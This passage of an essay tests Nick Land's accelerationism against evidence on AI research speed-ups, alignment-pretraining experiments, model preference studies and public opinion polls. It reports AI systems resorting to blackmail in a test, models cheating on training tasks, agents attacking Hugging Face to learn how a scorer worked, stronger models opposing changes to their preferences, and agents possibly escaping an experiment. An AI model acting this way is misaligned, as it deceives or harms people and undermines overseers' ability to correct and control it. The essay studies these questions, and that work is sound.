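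Srnicek and Williams mostly demanded full automation rather than predicting it, but *Inventing the Future* repeats estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 per cent of jobs within two decades. American employers had about 17 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than ten years earlier. That doesn't refute the estimates, because they concern what machines could do rather than how employers would use them, and about nine years of the forecast period remain.

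### How fast AI is improving

Land's main forecast was of a runaway, which would show up in the measurements as a shrinking doubling time.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in January that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on its previous set of tasks. The horizon grows nearly sevenfold in a year at the first rate and less than fivefold at the second, so changing the test greatly affected the apparent speed of progress.

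The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time-horizon curve can steepen as models move through the 2-to-30-minute range even if underlying progress has not sped up.

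METR extended the test in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models did less well on the new tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

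Work inside AI companies gives a similar picture. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can handle in real research. He is right about the current level, since agents still fail at more than half of tasks that take a person an afternoon. But the same data show rapid growth. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at that success rate had at least doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower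 growth when agents must succeed 80 per cent of the time, a standard that matters more to someone who wants to leave them unsupervised.

### The doubling at Anthropic

The clearest sign that progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this.

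It is less certain how much of this AI caused. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess of about 80 per cent, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer.

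Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to tell by how much, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

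Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the release of its coding agent. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, the company as a whole could be speeding up by much less. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

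### Whether the loop sustains itself

Feedback can speed up progress that still depends on a growing supply of researchers and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if that supply stopped growing. They in effect estimate p in the growth equation for technocapital, though for a single industry.

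In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

1. The return on research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
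2. The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch index.
3. The number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that increase directly. Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to growth of about 9 per cent a point. They think the survey answer is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop was below the threshold over that period.

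Even a loop below the threshold can have large effects. At 9 per cent a point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.56 per cent, then another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. Such a loop could more than double the pace of progress while relying on growth from outside. METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, and does not show that a runaway has begun.

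The loop is probably getting stronger, since the 9 per cent is an average over a period that began when AI hardly helped. Employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Taken literally, that doubling would pass the threshold if the two models were less than about four and a half points apart. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

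Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI may improve quickly at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at the rest of the economy's work. METR's November results fit that pattern.

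Politics may also slow the industry's growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Land's theory allows for such resistance but expects it to fail. The cancellations are too recent, and the industry is growing too fast, to show whether he is right.

Land was writing about capitalism as a whole, where the evidence for a runaway is much weaker. Investment in AI did account for almost 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025, according to the *New Yorker* profile, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Investors fund most of AI companies' spending because they expect future profits, much as Land described in "Teleoplexy". But Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their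 firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The world economy still grows by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as it did when Land presented "Meltdown".

### Why rapid progress confirms only part of the theory

Land correctly expected machines to become far more capable, at a time when most philosophers gave the matter little thought. But this progress supports his theory over its rivals only if the rivals made it less likely, and others anticipated it without relying on the idea that capital is a mind. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published equations for how much language models would improve with more data and computing power.

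Rapid progress might, for example, be 90 per cent likely if Land's theory is true, and 80 per cent likely on the ordinary view that companies invest in whatever becomes profitable. Seeing rapid progress should then raise someone's confidence in Land's theory from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also expected very capable machines, but drew the opposite conclusion from Land about what people should do.

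A fairer test would use the claims that distinguish Land from the others. He held that capital drives the process, but governments and universities funded much of the early work on neural networks, when few companies were interested. He also held that humans would drop out of it, but METR found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. This could change soon, and METR saw some signs that it will.

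Other forecasters have given dates and odds, which will make their forecasts easier to judge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, it will support Good's forecast as much as Land's. The evidence would favour Land's in particular only if the process continued while the major governments made a serious joint effort to stop it, which they have not yet tried to do.

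## Experiments on language models

Researchers can already test parts of two accelerationist ideas on language models. One is hyperstition, the Warwick group's claim that some fictions make themselves real. The other is Land's claim that a mind's goals change as it becomes more capable. The experiments support a mild version of hyperstition but give very little support to Land's claim.

### Fictions that make themselves real

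The Warwick group Ccru explained hyperstition in a work of fiction, *Lemurian Time War*. In it, an informant believes that a story the novelist William Burroughs published in 1987 guided a pirate captain around 1700. Burroughs finds an old copy of the story in a library in 1958, before he has written it. *Lemurian Time War* loosely defines hyperstition as "fictions that make themselves real", and its narrators admit they find much of the informant's tale implausible.

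Land gives a more sober definition of hyperstition in an interview in Orphan Drift Archive's *Hyperstition*, calling it "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". Unlike a superstition, which he considers merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps to cause what it describes. But he also told Carstens (2010), in *Hyperstition*, that such an idea begins as a germ "retro-deposited out of the future".

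Land's claim is stronger than the ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton described and named in 1948. In Merton's example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank later fails as a result. Land's claim is about time itself. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on his philosophy, identifies two main features of his theory: the future exists just as much as the past does, and it can interfere with the present.

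Nobody has tested the stronger claim. A test would require changing the future and seeing whether the past changed with it. The ordinary claim is enough to explain Carstens's main examples, Christianity and free-market capitalism, since people believed in them and acted on those beliefs. The left-accelerationists also needed only the ordinary claim. A passage in *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* calls for visions of a post-capitalist future that could help bring it about.

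A story coming true is not enough to establish even the ordinary claim that the story helped bring about what it described. If a novelist imagines a disobedient computer and engineers later build one, the novel may have influenced them, or the novelist may have foreseen a real difficulty. Historians can rarely tell which. With language models, however, researchers can change the stories and keep nearly everything else the same.

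### Training models on stories about AI

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a large collection of text, which includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. Its developers then have it answer as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in that text are treacherous, the model may predict that an assistant in a difficult situation would be treacherous too. Since a model acts by producing the words it predicts, the prediction can fulfil itself. Some AI safety researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

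In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and of sinister nonhuman minds, about 9 per cent of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, including invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The AIs misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's.

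The team then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas but not the other 1,503, so that the team could test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

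| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to situations they did not cover. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect in the situations they covered and none in others. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The model trained on extra bad examples made it about that often, so it was far from consistently preferring misaligned choices.

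The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models more misaligned, since removing that writing lowered the misalignment rate by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed harmless discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the result does not show that the frightening stories caused the difference.

All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time in the situations the documents covered, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model with the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training can correct bad behaviour more easily once a model has learned to represent it. But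 they also found that some ways of adding the bad documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment, so the order of the training material matters as well as its content.

The team used about a tenth as many documents when it added good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, rather than throughout. The misalignment rate after the further training was 15.2 per cent with the late examples, compared with 13.2 per cent with the larger set. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with either method.

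Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. A run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which may be why no independent team seems to have repeated the study. The models were too small for long tasks, so the dilemmas measure only which action a model picks in a written scenario. The further training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

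Anthropic has reported similar effects in much larger models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on fictional stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, improved Claude's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the stories. Training on prompts very similar to a test in which Claude had resorted to blackmail made blackmail rarer, but did not improve the results of a separate assessment. Anthropic believes the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). That is plausible, but to confirm it Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without such text.

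*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts Anthropic researchers' finding that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks began to misbehave in other ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the models were first trained on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. But Tice and colleagues found that training a model on documents about good AIs did not stop it from misbehaving more broadly after narrow training on unsafe examples.

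These experiments cover only half of Land's circuit, the effect of text on machines. In the other half, machines misbehave and people write about it, and later models learn from that writing. As with the feedback loop in AI research, the circuit would run away only if each extra percentage point of misbehaviour in one model led to at least one extra point in the next, and nobody has measured whether it does.

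People can also interrupt the circuit. Frightening stories about AI led researchers to write reassuring ones, so a prophecy can help to prevent what it predicts. The organisation Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of these reassuring stories for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues. The largest effect in the study was one that people had chosen to produce, which is awkward for Land. If stories do shape machines, the people who select the stories have some influence over what the machines become.

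### What larger models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how preferences differ between weaker and stronger models, though they did not set out to settle the dispute between Land and defenders of the orthogonality thesis. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

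They then looked for a score, or utility, for each outcome that would predict the choices. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome x has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its score fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

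Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models had more coherent preferences. Choosing at random between each pair of outcomes would produce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and to valuing some situations as means to better ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

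This fits Jessica Taylor's suggestion that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Land's position requires a change in the content of models' preferences, and the results on this are mostly against him. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but this preference did not grow with their ability. Stronger models generally disliked coercive power more. They were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show today's models actively resisting such changes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, unlike Land, predicted that a mind would protect its present goals.

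Stronger models had more similar preferences, which looks better for Land because it is what would happen if intelligence led every mind to the same preferences. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models resemble one another because companies train them on much of the same text. The shared preferences include political leanings, which are hard to explain by intelligence alone. The team could also change a model's preferences by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations outside its training.

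The comparison also mixes ability with other differences between the models, since the 23 models came from different developers. The team ranked them mainly by their scores on a broad knowledge test and did not follow a single mind as it grew more intelligent.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

Other researchers question whether answers like these reveal stable preferences. *Style over Story* (2025) summarises evidence that models can change their answers substantially when someone rewords a question or reorders the options, and that their scores on personality questionnaires can shift after irrelevant changes to the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for order effects by presenting each pair of options both ways round. This method reasonably treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, but some of the apparent growth in decisiveness may only mean that stronger models are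 less likely to choose an option for its position.

The most startling figures in "Utility Engineering" (2025) are also the most fragile. The paper estimates that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates come from curves fitted to many choices, and a slight preference can produce a large ratio. Suppose that multiplying the number of lives by ten raises the score a model gives an outcome by only 0.5, and that Japan scores 0.5 higher when the numbers are equal. The rate is then ten to one, but if the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose Japan only 69 per cent of the time at equal numbers. The ratio would be large mainly because the number of lives has so little effect on the score. The models also had to choose one option and could not answer that all lives count equally.

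A preference should also affect what a model does, and if it doesn't, there is reason to doubt that the model has it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' preferences and their behavior, and tests whether the outcomes a model ranks highly also work as incentives. It cites another 2026 study in which models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but the preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance.

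Behaviour outside questionnaires may therefore be more revealing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked. That is an instrumental goal, because an agent that understands the scorer can get a better score. The attack shows that capable systems will pursue instrumental goals well beyond what their developers intended, as both Land and his opponents expected. We can infer little from it about final goals, since an agent might seek a high score for its own sake or from a habit acquired in training. If anything, the attack is weak evidence against Land, because the agents used their abilities to pursue a score that people had set for them.

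### A better test of Land's claim

All of these models learned from human writing, and companies then trained them to behave in particular ways. Answers that favour a model's survival may imitate people or the robots in films, and answers that oppose coercion may reflect the developer's rules. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, 1 per cent of the training text was enough to cut misaligned choices from 45 per cent to 9. If so little text can have that effect, a model's answers are poor evidence about what goals intelligence has by nature. That makes them weak evidence against Land as well as his critics, since he can say that no current model is free enough to show what an unconstrained mind would choose.

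A better test would use agents trained in a simulated world without any human text. Researchers would give different groups unrelated final goals, such as stacking blocks or keeping a tank at a steady temperature, and then increase the agents' ability in stages without changing what they were rewarded for. The agents would need to be able to rewrite their own goals and understand the effects of doing so.

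The end of each run would be the most informative part, because new abilities could no longer serve the original goal. An agent that wanted intelligence only as a means would stop improving itself and stack blocks, much as the paperclip maker stops building factories in its final year. If Land is right, more and more agents would keep improving themselves as their ability rose, whatever goal they started with. If Taylor is right, their goals would change but not converge. If the goals did not change, that would count against Land's claim. Researchers would also have to vary the length of the runs and tell the agents when each one would end, because an agent might otherwise keep improving itself out of habit.

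Letting the agents compete would instead show which goals help an agent win, as lumpenspace's argument from selection requires, but not whether any agent had changed its goals.

Researchers could safely test Land's claim on weak agents, but he could reply that those agents were too limited to think about their goals. Meeting that objection would require stronger agents that were free to rewrite their own goals, and if Land is right, nobody could count on them to stay inside the experiment.

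## Surveys and reports on who holds these views

Few Americans think AI is developing too slowly. From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of them thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A larger share of Democrats than Republicans answered "too quickly", but 54 per cent of Republicans also did.

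Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the other two answers, with 14 per cent wanting companies to keep their present pace and 5 per cent wanting them to speed up.

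CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac's apparently contradictory result was for a stop that would end once the systems had passed an evaluation, which is much easier to support.

Earlier polls also found that large majorities wanted caution. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covered a poll by Axios and Harris, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* described the network's own poll of registered voters.

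| Poll | Date | Slower or more careful | Present pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | 72% | Not reported | 8% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | 77% | Not offered | 23% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | About 80% | Not offered | About 20% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 77%, including 30% for a stop | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Question wording probably explains most of the variation in the last column. In the Axios Harris and Fox polls, people had to choose between speed and care, and a fifth or more chose speed. In the other polls, fewer than a tenth did. These differences also make the table unreliable as evidence of a trend.

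Even voters who chose rapid development may not be accelerationists. Fox described it as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, so a voter could choose it out of fear of China without wanting to free markets from political restraint. Others may simply want new medicines soon.

In the Fox News poll, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least once a month. An accelerationist could argue that this use shows what people want, but a person can use today's chatbots and still want companies to develop the next ones more slowly.

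### Superintelligence and human extinction

Americans are also wary of superintelligence in particular. At the end of September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In September 2023, 63 per cent of the 1,118 people in another AI Policy Institute survey wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

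In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger Land and his critics mostly argue about.

These answers matter for Richard Sutton's view that succession should be voluntary, because developers can hardly claim people's consent if most oppose building the successor at all. The answers don't show whether people would object to being replaced by machines they considered safe and admirable. A 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute addresses that question a little more directly. In it, 69 per cent of the American adults surveyed supported a ban on sentient AI, and sentience is the quality Daniel Faggella most wants a successor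 to have.

The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but only about a quarter thought the difference between 80 per cent dead and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead.

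Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste implies that the second difference is much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Most participants seem to have thought about the people who would die rather than those who would never be born. Nearly half chose the second difference as the greater one when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About three quarters did when the survivors' descendants would enjoy a far better world.

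The sterilisation result suggests that many people think the end of humanity would be a serious loss even if nobody died early. This bears on Derek Shiller's proposal, in which humanity dies out by having fewer children. A successionist could cite the last result as evidence that people care about how good the future is. However, the participants judged a future for human descendants, so the study can't show whether a splendid future for machines would console them.

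### Researchers and other countries

AI researchers have been much more divided than the public. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current rate and 38 per cent a faster one. The share who chose a faster rate was nearly five times the 8 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, although the questions differ and AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

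The latest edition of that survey appeared in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe loss of control. The two results can both be right, because someone can want faster progress without thinking the risk is zero, as Bostrom's calculations about existing people showed.

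Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller, more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October. Almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so some respondents held both views.

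Optimism about AI is much more common in parts of Asia than in the United States. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85 per cent of respondents in China, 80 per cent in India and 77 per cent in Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 38 per cent in the United States. The question was about consumer products, not superintelligence, and online surveys in these Asian countries tend to reach educated city dwellers. The Korea Times reports that researchers educated in Asia rated the risk of catastrophe higher than those educated in Europe or North America.

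In Russia, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an early-November online survey of 1,800 adults. Fifty-nine per cent thought the fear that AI could escape human control was justified, and 31 per cent thought it exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, whereas AP-NORC found that Americans under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60.

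Income may explain more. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited by The Korea Times, 60 per cent of Americans with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do them more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, compared with 26 per cent of those with household incomes below $50,000. People with more money have more to gain from rising share prices and can better afford to lose a job, so their optimism, even if correct, is a poor guide to how everybody else will fare.

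### How much influence Land has

Accelerationists could still matter a lot if the few people who agree with them run AI companies or advise governments. In October 2025 the occult researcher Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson, on one of the world's most popular podcasts, that Land was "huge in Silicon Valley". In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona credits this claim with spreading Land's ideas. Long articles on Land followed in several publications. According to Spike Art Magazine, *Tablet* called him "the most important name in Silicon Valley you've never heard of". The number of articles is weak evidence of his influence, since many describe the same podcast, the same party and the same few admirers.

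Marc Andreessen is the most important of these admirers. He included Land among the "patron saints" of his manifesto and has called him his "favorite philosopher", according to the *New Yorker* profile that Kritik Bakış reposted. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. His firm also discussed Land in a podcast episode, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), though most of the episode was about electricity. These sources show that Andreessen admires Land, but not that Land shaped the firm's views on AI regulation. The list of patron saints runs to dozens of names, including Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol, so being on it is weak evidence of such influence.

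People can admire a novelist's books without sharing his politics. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) examines why Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman all say they like the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist who wrote about a society without money in which benevolent machines look after everyone. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in the books, but he did not become a socialist.

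People who use the same accelerationist vocabulary may also hold different beliefs. Altman's post "You cannot out-accelerate me" could be a statement of philosophy, a boast about his company or a joke, and a person can say "technocapital" and mean only that technology companies need investors. Blaze Media observes that "accelerationist" has become a catch-all label for many groups that celebrate technology's destructive power. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), an essay whose author has written a book on Land, criticizes both terrorists and technology enthusiasts for treating accelerationism as a weapon, when Land had something much darker in mind.

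To show causal influence, someone would have to find a decision that would have been different if Land had never written. Andreessen's opposition to AI regulation is a poor candidate, because his firm invests in AI companies and had a financial reason to oppose regulation anyway. Better evidence would be a decision that cost its maker money, along with a record from the time giving Land's argument as the reason. The founders of e/acc credit Land in a footnote to their *Notes*, so he influenced at least one manifesto. Nobody has yet traced a law or a training run to his writing in the same way.

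About a hundred people attended the party for Land in San Francisco in early 2026, held at the house of David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney. Richard Craib, whose hedge fund uses AI to choose its trades, had paid to fly Land in. Late in the evening, a group of mostly young guests gathered around Land at a fire pit, and many said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. The *New Yorker* writer found them starstruck but not noticeably right-wing. They also seemed unsure about what they were building. One asked what the point of politics was if humanity was doomed, and another asked about the point of having children.

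The party shows that some people who build AI find Land fascinating, but not how common that is, because the hosts chose the guests and OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people who were not there. Not everyone had come for the philosophy. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* quotes a guest who called philosophy "so boring" while waiting for Land to speak. The article claims that his ideas have begun to influence the policies of the world's most powerful people, but names no policy. Another guest, the podcaster Justin Murphy, thought the night probably marked the end of the "dissident" right, since its members had already got what they wanted.

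Land told Compact in 2025 that he had "no idea" how far his influence reached and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He thought Flynn and Carlson had the causation backwards. In his view, both his ideas and the technology came from the future, so his ideas had not passed into Silicon Valley. This explanation would fit any resemblance between his books and the industry, which makes his influence impossible to measure.

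The reply does point to the possibility that Land and the engineers resemble each other because they drew on the same sources. Land's writing in the 1990s drew on *Neuromancer* and the *Terminator* films, which many engineers also know. Compact notes that his 1994 remarks on flat networks were much like what *Wired* writers were saying at the time. An engineer who had read Moravec and *Wired* could arrive at much of Land's outlook without having heard of him.

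### The quarrel with effective altruists

The influence of effective altruists is easier to trace because they spent money to gain it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat in return. Such connections helped turn a philosophical dispute into one about who controlled AI.

The quarrel became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In October Andreessen listed existential risk among the enemies in his manifesto. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Supporters of e/acc blamed effective altruism, to which two of the four directors who removed him had ties. Altman returned within five days, after nearly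 all the staff threatened to leave.

The two sides also fought over legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. A group that had received money from effective altruists co-sponsored the bill, Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, and the governor vetoed it. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. These events are good evidence that opponents of regulation have power, but they could have spent the money for commercial reasons alone.

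Labels predicted people's positions poorly. The political strategist Steve Bannon has called Musk "one of the top accelerationists", but Musk signed the 2023 letter and supported SB 1047. Many effective altruists are enthusiastic about nuclear power, new vaccines and economic growth, but not about advanced AI.

### The TESCREAL thesis

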